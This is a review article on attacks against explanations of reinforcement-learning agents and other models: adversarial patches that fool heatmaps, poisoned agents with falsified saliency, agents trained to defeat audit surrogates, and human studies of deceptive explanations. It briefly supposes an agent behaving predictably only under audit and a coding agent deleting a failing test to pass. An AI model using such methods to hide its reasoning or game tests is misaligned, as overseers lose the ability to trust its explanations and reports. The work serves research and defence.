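At each step t, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state sₜ, such as a frame of a video game, and its policy chooses an action aₜ. The agent then receives a reward rₜ and moves to the next state. Training aims to maximise the return,

R = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,

where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many agents also estimate Q(s, a), the return they can expect after taking action a in state s.

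### What there is to explain

An explanation can concern a single action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a method by Greydanus and colleagues that blurs one small area of an Atari game frame at a time, measures how much the agent's policy changes, and produces a heatmap of the frame.

Other methods look for the steps that decided the result of an episode, which is one complete run of the task. *EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, trains a model to predict an episode's final result from its states and actions, then uses the model's weights to rank the steps. In a game of Pong that the agent won, the top-ranked steps were those in which it hit the ball towards a corner its opponent could barely reach.

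A researcher can explain a whole policy by recording many states and actions and fitting a small decision tree that predicts the action from the state. For a delivery robot, the tree might predict a left turn whenever the goal is on the left and the way is clear.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed reward decomposition, which explains which part of the reward an agent is pursuing. Suppose a robot expects a return of 8 from turning left (10 for the delivery, minus 2 for the risk of a collision) and 5 from turning right (10 minus 5). The breakdown shows that the robot turned left to avoid a collision.

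Most of the evidence concerns heatmaps. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a heatmap covers only the current state and leaves out the agent's plan, its goal and outside events.

### A patch that changes the action

Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) presented the first attacks on agents' explanations in *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*. They used the standard algorithms A3C and DQN to train agents to play Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and attacked two backpropagation-based explainers.

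In one attack, the attacker knows the agent's network and alters what the agent sees, but only within a fixed region of the frame. The altered frame is

s̃ₜ = (1 − M) × sₜ + M × δ,

where M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and δ is the patch. The attacker uses the same patch at every attacked step, so they don't need to compute a new one during the game. To find δ, they take the frames of a normal game and minimise the average of

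score of the original action + λ × exp(importance of the patched pixels).

The attack lowers the original action's score to push the agent toward a different action, and lowers the patch's importance to keep the heatmap from highlighting the patch as the cause. GEAttack similarly hides the edges that changed a graph network's label. The agent acts differently at every step where the patch succeeds, so this is not an explanation-only attack.

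The attacker tries to preserve the return by applying the patch only at the 10% of steps where the Q-values of the available actions vary least. If three moves are worth 5.0, 4.9 and 4.9, a wrong move lowers the expected return by only 0.1. Attacking a lower-variance state does not always reduce the return less, although Huai and colleagues state as a lemma that it does. With values of 5, 3 and 3, any wrong move lowers the expected return by 2, while with values of 10, 9 and 0, the variance is much higher but switching to the second-best move lowers it by only 1.

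In the experiments, the patch covered about a quarter of the frame. The return stayed close to that of the unattacked agent in all three games, and it fell much further when the researchers patched the 10% of steps with the highest variance. They also proved limits on the lost return, but the proofs assume that the patch changes how the game responds while the agent still acts on the true state. In the actual attack, the patch changes only what the agent sees, so the experiments are better evidence of how much return the agent loses.

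The evidence that the attack fooled the explainer is a single frame of Pong. The agent moved up when it should have moved down, and the heatmap did not highlight the patch in the top left corner. Huai and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They also do not show the heatmap for a patch designed only to change the action, which the heatmap might also have failed to highlight.

The patch may also be easier to see than the paper suggests. Huai and colleagues limit its values to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat this as a limit on how much the frame changes. But their formula replaces the pixels under the patch instead of adding to them, so a white pixel there would darken by at least 0.88.

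### A poisoned agent with the same score

The other attack changes the agent. Someone downloads a trained agent from a supplier who has secretly retrained it to minimise

usual training loss + λ × Σ exp(importance of each pixel that originally ranked in the top k).

The supplier doesn't need the original training data, because they can collect new data by letting the agent play. Huai and colleagues tested this on DQN agents with gradient heatmaps, setting k to 706 of the 7,056 pixels. The poisoned agents earned about the same return as the originals in all three games. In Pong, only about 10% of the original top 706 pixels were still in the top 706.

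Two random sets of 706 pixels would also overlap by 10%, so the new heatmaps were essentially unrelated to the old ones. However, further training might alter a heatmap even without the penalty, and the experiment did not test this.

The paper also doesn't report how often the poisoned agent chose the same action as the original. Two Pong players can win by the same margin while making different moves. If the poisoned agent relies on different parts of the screen, its new heatmap is correct. Heo and colleagues addressed this problem for image networks by disturbing the highlighted regions and observing how the prediction responded, but Huai and colleagues did not run a similar check. Other researchers could, since the code for the poisoning attack is public in RenqinCai's *MPDRLI* repository.

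*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) uses almost the same method for a benign purpose. It retrains an agent so that its gradient heatmaps resemble its perturbation-based ones, while a second loss term keeps its outputs close to those of the original. The retrained agents still performed well. This suggests that an attacker could meet a stricter condition by using false heatmaps as the targets, although these might be harder to learn.

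### No direct successor

As of December 2026, there still seems to be no direct follow-up to these attacks. Research on attacking agents has continued, but with targets other than explanations. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a library for testing agents against attacks, reviews work on altering observations, poisoning rewards and manipulating environments, all of which targets the agent's behaviour.

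The nearest later work trains agents that a decision tree can't imitate. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, want to stop opponents from predicting an agent's moves. After each episode they fit a small tree to some of the agent's moves, measure its accuracy A on others, and give the agent a final reward of

[(1 − λ) × task result + λ × (1 − 2A)] × steps remaining.

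In one game, a "minnow" has to get past a "shark" to the opposite wall. With λ = 0.5, the minnow won often and the tree predicted it poorly. The minnow briefly approached the shark and then weaved past, whereas an ordinary agent took a more direct route. Adding random noise to the ordinary agent's moves did not make it equally hard to predict, so randomness alone did not explain the tree's poor predictions.

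This training makes the explanation useless rather than false, because anyone who checks the tree's accuracy will see that it fails. The training also changes the agent's behaviour, which model manipulation is supposed to preserve. A more deceptive agent would act in ways the tree can easily predict during an audit and behave differently elsewhere.

### Misleading heatmaps without an attacker

People can draw false conclusions from an agent's heatmaps even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers in 11 papers had based on such heatmaps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

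Atrey and colleagues then tested claims of their own by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and heatmaps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall. A popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the bricks sideways should move the highlighting with them. Instead, the heatmaps highlighted the tunnel less when the bricks moved left and more when they moved right.

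In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the heatmaps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers changed this display in four ways, such as fixing the score or resetting it at intervals. The agent earned different rewards each time, usually because it died early, but the highlighting of the score hardly changed. They also found no substantial link between how close an enemy was and how strongly the heatmap highlighted it.

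These results cover one type of agent in two games, and they cast more doubt on how people interpret the heatmaps than on the heatmaps themselves. A heatmap may be accurate because the agent really does respond to a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left. But the results also show that similar heatmaps can accompany very different behaviour, so a supplier might mislead a customer by choosing which frames to show. Common practice makes this easy, since researchers typically make heatmaps for one agent and a few decisions, then inspect them by eye, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

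### Accurate explanations that help an attacker

The attacks in Cheng and colleagues' survey use explanations to decide when or where to disturb an agent. For example, Guo and colleagues collected 2,000 games that an agent had won and found the 30 steps that the explainer EDGE most often ranked as critical. They forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. Its win rate in Pong fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when they used other explainers to choose the steps. The main comparison doesn't include 30 steps chosen at random, so it is unclear how much any explanation helped.

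According to Cheng and colleagues, later work substantially reduced agents' rewards by disturbing 10% of steps, and more faithful explanations led to stronger attacks. Developers can use the same approach to find weaknesses. *xSRL* (2024) maps an agent's behaviour as a graph, identifies safety-critical states, and forces bad actions there to see what goes wrong.

Like these attackers, some defences rely on accurate explanations. SHINE, by Yuan and colleagues, uses explanations to locate the trigger in a backdoored agent. A trigger designed not to appear in the explanation might defeat SHINE, as the disguised backdoor defeated SentiNet on images, but no published work seems to have tested this.

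### What a test has to hold fixed

An attack on an agent's explanations has to preserve later actions as well as the current one, whereas an attack on a classifier preserves a single label. The A3C agents in the experiments by Huai and colleagues carry information from one frame to the next, so an altered frame could leave the current action unchanged but change the next one.

Preserving the return is not enough either, because different routes can have the same return. Suppose a warehouse robot starts at square (0, 0) and has to reach a shelf at (2, 1). Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the shelf adds 10, so every three-move route to the shelf has an undiscounted return of 7.

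| Step | Original run | Attack that preserves only the return | Attack that preserves every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at (0, 0), moves right | at (0, 0), moves up | at (0, 0), moves right |
| 2 | at (1, 0), moves right | at (0, 1), moves right | at (1, 0), moves right |
| 3 | at (2, 0), moves up | at (1, 1), moves right | at (2, 0), moves up |
| Return | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the attack preserves only the return, the explanations should change because the robot takes a different route. At step 1 it makes a different move, and at step 2 it makes the same move from a different square, perhaps for a different reason. A researcher who checked only the return would count both changed explanations as successes for the attacker. When the attack preserves every action, the robot visits the same squares, so a different route can't be the reason an explanation changes.

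The same actions can still lead to different returns if chance affects the outcome. If a forklift sometimes blocks the shelf, the same three moves yield a return of either 7 or −3. A study should therefore repeat the original and attacked runs with the same random events, and report both the actions and the return.

A researcher can test a poisoned agent by showing it the states from the original agent's episodes and comparing the two agents' actions. The researcher also has to let the poisoned agent play on its own. If it agrees with the original on 99% of steps, and its disagreements are independent, it has only a 37% chance of matching the original's actions for 100 steps.

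A robot that steers by angle will rarely repeat an action exactly, so the test needs a tolerance for actions. It also needs one for position, since a heading error of 1 degree puts the robot about 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how disturbances compound over time, and sets their size using a learned estimate of the return that would follow. This could help an attacker preserve the return, but not the individual actions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe (2026) proves that an agent's sensitivity to changes in the state affects its defence against attacks on its behaviour, particularly early in an episode.

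Even if the robot's behaviour stays the same, the researcher has to check whether the new explanation is false. If a heatmap highlights the forklift, they can move the forklift and see whether the robot changes its route, much as Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks.

For explanations that pick out key moments, Guo and colleagues provide a suitable test. They replay the recorded actions up to the stretch that the explainer ranked as critical, substitute random actions during it, and let the agent finish the game. The score is

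log(length of the stretch / length of the episode) − log(change in the result / largest possible change),

and a lower score is better. If a stretch covers 10% of the episode and disrupting it changes the result by 80% of the maximum, the score is about −2.1. If an attack made the explainer choose an equally long stretch that changes the result by only 5%, the score would rise to about 0.7.

### Language-model agents

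Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, including agents that browse websites or edit code. The experiments on games and simulated robots did not test such agents, but the problem of holding behaviour fixed applies to them too.

Suppose a coding agent reads a failing test, edits a file and runs all the tests. In one run it repairs the program, and in another it deletes the failing test. All the remaining tests pass in both runs, so a reward based on passing tests would be the same, even though the explanation "I fixed the bug" is true only of the first run.

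A useful condition is that the original and attacked runs make the same changes to files and send the same messages. Requiring the actions to match word for word would be too strict, because two differently worded commands can do the same thing.

An Atari agent's heatmap is not part of its input, so altering the heatmap can't affect the agent's next move. Rewriting a language-model agent's earlier reasoning may change its next action, however, because that reasoning is often included in the input.

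Other explanations, such as influence functions, concern the training data rather than the agent's decisions. Cheng and colleagues report that influence functions perform poorly on large language models, possibly because calculating them at that scale requires rough approximations and because changing a model's weights does not necessarily change its behaviour. Before testing an attack on such an explanation, a researcher would have to remove the training examples the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, and confirm that the model's behaviour changes.

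## Studies of people and evidence from deployed systems

Researchers have to show manipulated explanations to people to learn whether they affect decisions. Measuring the distance between heatmaps or lists of scores isn't enough, because a large change can have no effect on a decision while a single omission can reverse it. If the model's output stays the same, a study should compare people who see the manipulated explanation with people who see an unmanipulated one. If the output is wrong, the study also needs a group that sees the wrong output without an explanation, because people may trust the output regardless of the explanation.

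### Same predictions, different reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a selective list of rules could win approval for a discriminatory bail model. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. It was 83% accurate at predicting which released defendants would flee or reoffend.

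The researchers measured each rule list by its fidelity, which is how often it makes the same prediction as the model. A list can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong features. For example, if everyone from one district belongs to one race, a rule about the district gives the same predictions as a rule about race. Their algorithm exploited such correlations by searching for short if-then rules that matched the model's predictions, excluding any that mentioned race or gender, and favouring those that mentioned the features the students wanted.

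In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three lists, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A list that mentions race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| A list that mentions none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
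| A list that mentions jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so one or two answers could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. The jump from 10% to 70% is too large to explain that way, and the reasons participants gave also centred on race and gender. They approved the model even though the researchers had warned them that the lists showed only correlations.

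The other six students could ask the explainer questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them would have deployed the model. This result is promising, but the group was tiny, and a supplier with something to hide is unlikely to let users question the explainer.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) manipulated feature scores instead of rules. Their participants estimated people's incomes, predicted reoffending, or looked for biased or toxic language in short texts. For each task, they saw an AI model's recommended answer and an explanation with scores for the features or words.

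The researchers first recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network, H, to predict them. They then searched for false scores e′ that minimised

prediction loss between H(x, y, e′) and the target decision,

where x is the case and y is the AI's recommendation. The scores also had to add up in favour of y, so that the explanation didn't visibly contradict the recommendation. The target depended on the group a person belonged to. In the income task it was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman.

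Another 310 people saw the false scores, and 603 saw genuine LIME or SHAP scores with the same recommendations. The false scores made decisions significantly less fair on at least one of two measures in three of the four tasks. They widened the gap between groups in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and in false negatives in the biased language task. The evidence of an effect in the toxic language task was only marginal.

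Participants rated the false explanations about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones. Li and Yin infer from these ratings that people generally failed to notice anything wrong.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing an explanation-only attack, because the recommendations stayed the same. The search for false scores started from random numbers, but no group saw random scores that hadn't been optimised, so some of the unfairness may have come from losing a useful explanation. The attacker needs no access to the AI model, but must control the display and have records of how earlier users responded.

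### Wrong answers with supporting reasons

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) showed crowdworkers film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative. Grad-CAM highlighted the words that supported the label. For a random selection of reviews, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the new label.

The researchers recruited 200 people and excluded those who answered too quickly or gave the same answer every time. The remaining 140 each judged 25 reviews, which gave 3,500 answers. They rated their agreement that the classification was correct on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for the original labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones, a statistically significant but small difference.

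The network was right only 87% of the time, so some of the reversed labels were probably correct. If the reviews were a random sample, correcting for this would widen the gap to only about 0.22.

It is less clear that the highlights caused the agreement, because no group saw reversed labels without highlights. Participants could read each review and judge its tone, so a gap this small may mean that many weren't paying much attention. The study also didn't test false highlights on a correct label, so it provides little evidence about attacks that change only the explanation.

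Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared the effect of an AI's verdict alone with that of a verdict plus an explanation. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then could revise each rating after seeing the AI's verdict. Some also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

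| Effect on belief | Wrong verdict alone | Added by a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total damage in both rows, and the explanations added the rest. Without a verdict-only group, all of the damage would have appeared to come from the explanations.

Doing well on a test of careful reasoning didn't significantly protect people. But they believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. The researchers had filtered GPT-3's output for quality, so unfiltered explanations might have persuaded fewer people.

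At least one trivia item was mislabelled. The statement that an aeroplane's black box is black was labelled true, so the "deceptive" explanation, which said that the box is bright orange, was correct. This error doesn't affect the figures in the table, which come from the headlines.

### The trust gap

The attacks on written explanations in *When AI Persuades* also aim to make people accept wrong answers. The researchers asked 205 people, recruited from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate 40 answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Each answer came with an explanation written by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. For a question q and a style of explanation s, the trust gap is

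ΔT(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer, explained in style s − average trust in the right answer, honestly explained.

People rate their trust in an answer from 1 to 7. The gap is their trust in the wrong answer minus their trust in the right one. For example, ratings of 4.9 for the wrong answer and 4.6 for the right one give a gap of +0.3. Even a gap of zero is bad, because it means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones.

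The paper's main claim is that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, rating them 4.53 and 4.59 respectively. This holds only for the 65% of ratings that people said they based on the explanation. Across all ratings, right answers scored 0.37 higher. When people relied on their own knowledge, they gave right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. Sorting the ratings this way favours the main claim, because people who spotted a wrong answer would often have cited their own knowledge as the reason.

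The explanations varied in their type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The two combinations with the largest gaps, +0.91 and +0.86, both cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. People generally trusted flattery and emotional appeals less. But there were 126 possible combinations, with an average of only about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right answers each, so the ranking is partly due to chance. The finding that citations and statistics helped is more reliable, because it held in nearly every subject.

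The type of question mattered more than the style:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
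| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

The researchers suggest that people are easier to mislead in "fact-driven" fields. But history is also full of facts, so a simpler explanation is that participants found the medical and business answers harder to check.

Younger and less educated participants distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for those aged 18 to 24 and −0.19 for those with some college education or less, compared with nearly −0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's degree. The younger and less educated groups probably overlap, since 84 participants were under 25 and some came from a university. The gap was widest for people over 65, at −1.07, but only five participants were in that group.

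The paper also lists people who already trusted AI among the most vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61. But they rated right answers 5.78, and by the paper's own measure, that gap of −1.17 puts them among the hardest to mislead.

Participants rated their trust but didn't have to act on it, and three quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate in a real product. No group saw a wrong answer without an explanation, and the experiment with headlines by Danry and colleagues suggests that the answer alone might have produced much of the trust. In both studies, the language model generated arguments for a conclusion it had been given, so the texts didn't describe how it had reached one.

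### Data types without a human study

Evidence that manipulated explanations mislead people covers only tables and text.

| Data type | Studies of people shown manipulated explanations | Related studies without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Lakkaraju and Bastani; Li and Yin | |
| Text classification | Schneider and colleagues; Li and Yin | |
| Answers written by language models | *When AI Persuades*; Danry and colleagues | |
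| Images | None known | *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* |
| Time series | None known | *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* |
| Images with text | None known | Kayser and colleagues |
| Graphs, audio and reinforcement learning | None known | |

Images are the most surprising gap in the studies of people, given how many technical attacks target them. Li and Yin leave images for later work. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate heatmaps from networks trained in three ways, but none of the heatmaps came from an attack. Hahnemann and colleagues did show annotators manipulated heatmaps, but only asked them to compare the heatmaps with the attacker's target.

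For time series, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Some of these differences did not affect how well people understood the AI. An attack could therefore lower an explanation's faithfulness score without misleading people further, at least on artificial data they have no prior knowledge about.

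Even for tables and text, nobody has tested whether the explanations produced by a technical attack mislead people. In these studies, the researchers wrote or selected the false explanations themselves. No participant saw an explanation that came from an altered input, a poisoned network or a model like the one Slack and colleagues built to deceive auditors. Those attacks produce less polished explanations, which people might find less convincing.

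### Evidence from real use

Researchers staged all of the technical attacks and the studies of people, playing the dishonest bank, supplier or hacker themselves. None of these papers documents someone falsifying a deployed system's explanations for gain. Such a case would be more likely to appear in an audit, a court file or an incident database than in a machine-learning paper, so its absence here is weak evidence that it has never happened.

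*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to everyday use. For seven weeks in early 2023, 18 people used a smart heating app called Squid, whose simple model they could inspect on a website. The researchers simulated attacks by adding malicious training data and tampering with the data behind the app's predictions. Participants made only limited use of the explanations, but some used them to work out what had gone wrong. The attacks targeted the model, not the explanations, and 18 people are too few to estimate how often an explanation would reveal an attack.

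If manipulation of explanations is rare, this may be partly because it is seldom worth the effort. A company that wants to give a customer a false reason can simply write one. An outsider usually wants to change the system's decision and may not care about the explanation.

Deployed systems may also be giving manipulated explanations without anyone noticing, since a customer typically sees only one explanation. Schneider and colleagues designed a check for outsiders who have many of a system's decisions and explanations. It trains 35 stand-in models on the reported decisions, generates explanations for the stand-ins, and raises an alarm if the system's explanations differ from the stand-ins' explanations by more than those differ from each other.

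On film reviews, this check reliably detected explanations in which the researchers had multiplied each score by a random factor between 0.2 and 1.8, but it could miss smaller distortions. Schneider and colleagues also prove that some lies are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. For example, a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and explains each label accordingly, is perfectly consistent.

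People may also rely on explanations too little for an attack to work. The heating study suggests this, but *When AI Persuades* suggests the opposite, since participants said they based most of their ratings on the explanation. However, those participants were shown an explanation 40 times and asked how much they trusted it, whereas users of the heating app had to choose to look at one.

### Who has the motive and the access

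Schneider et al. and *When AI Persuades* describe several hypothetical attackers who need very different levels of access. The table also includes the supplier of a backdoored model, as in Fang and Choromanska's experiments, and lists what might expose each attacker.

| Attacker | Motive | What they can change | What might expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer | Use health data that the law forbids it to use | The model, the explainer and the records it gives an auditor | Test applicants who differ only in their health |
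| A bank employee | Reject someone they dislike and blame the model | The reported decision and reasons | A log of what the model recommended |
| A doctor | Give some patients a treatment that takes less effort | The reported recommendation and reasons | The same kind of log |
| Someone who has broken into a financial assistant's software | Steer customers towards a bad investment | The text of the explanation | A comparison with the model's original text |
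| A supplier of a pretrained model | Hide a backdoor from the buyer | The weights and training data | Tests on inputs that contain the trigger, if the buyer can find it |

The insurer is in the strongest position because it has a lasting financial motive and controls everything an auditor sees. The employee and the doctor need no technical skill, and a secure log would expose them more reliably than any test of the explainer.

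### What the law requires

Laws that require organisations to explain their decisions also give some organisations a motive to invent reasons. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions. On request, French public bodies must disclose the data and parameters behind an algorithmic decision about a person and, where appropriate, how they were weighted.

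The EU's AI Act adds further duties, but most of those that concern explanations don't apply yet. Article 50, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company can comply with it without explaining any decision.

The stricter rules cover high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. Mills reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for the eight categories of stand-alone high-risk system by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, also says that the Act will take full effect in 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls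 the 2026 changes largely cosmetic and says that they only gave Brussels more time. She objects that the rules for high-risk systems demand too much.

Once the postponed rules apply, Article 13 will require suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 15 will require protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 is aimed at outsiders who tamper with a system, so it covers the hacker in the table better than the insurer.

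Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the responsible organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is less clear when people can start using this right, because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

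None of these articles requires a specific explanation method, such as SHAP, or a test of faithfulness. An invented reason would presumably breach Article 86, but the person who receives it would have little chance of proving that. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that guarantee auditors access to the model, so they can compute the explanation and compare it with the one the customer received.
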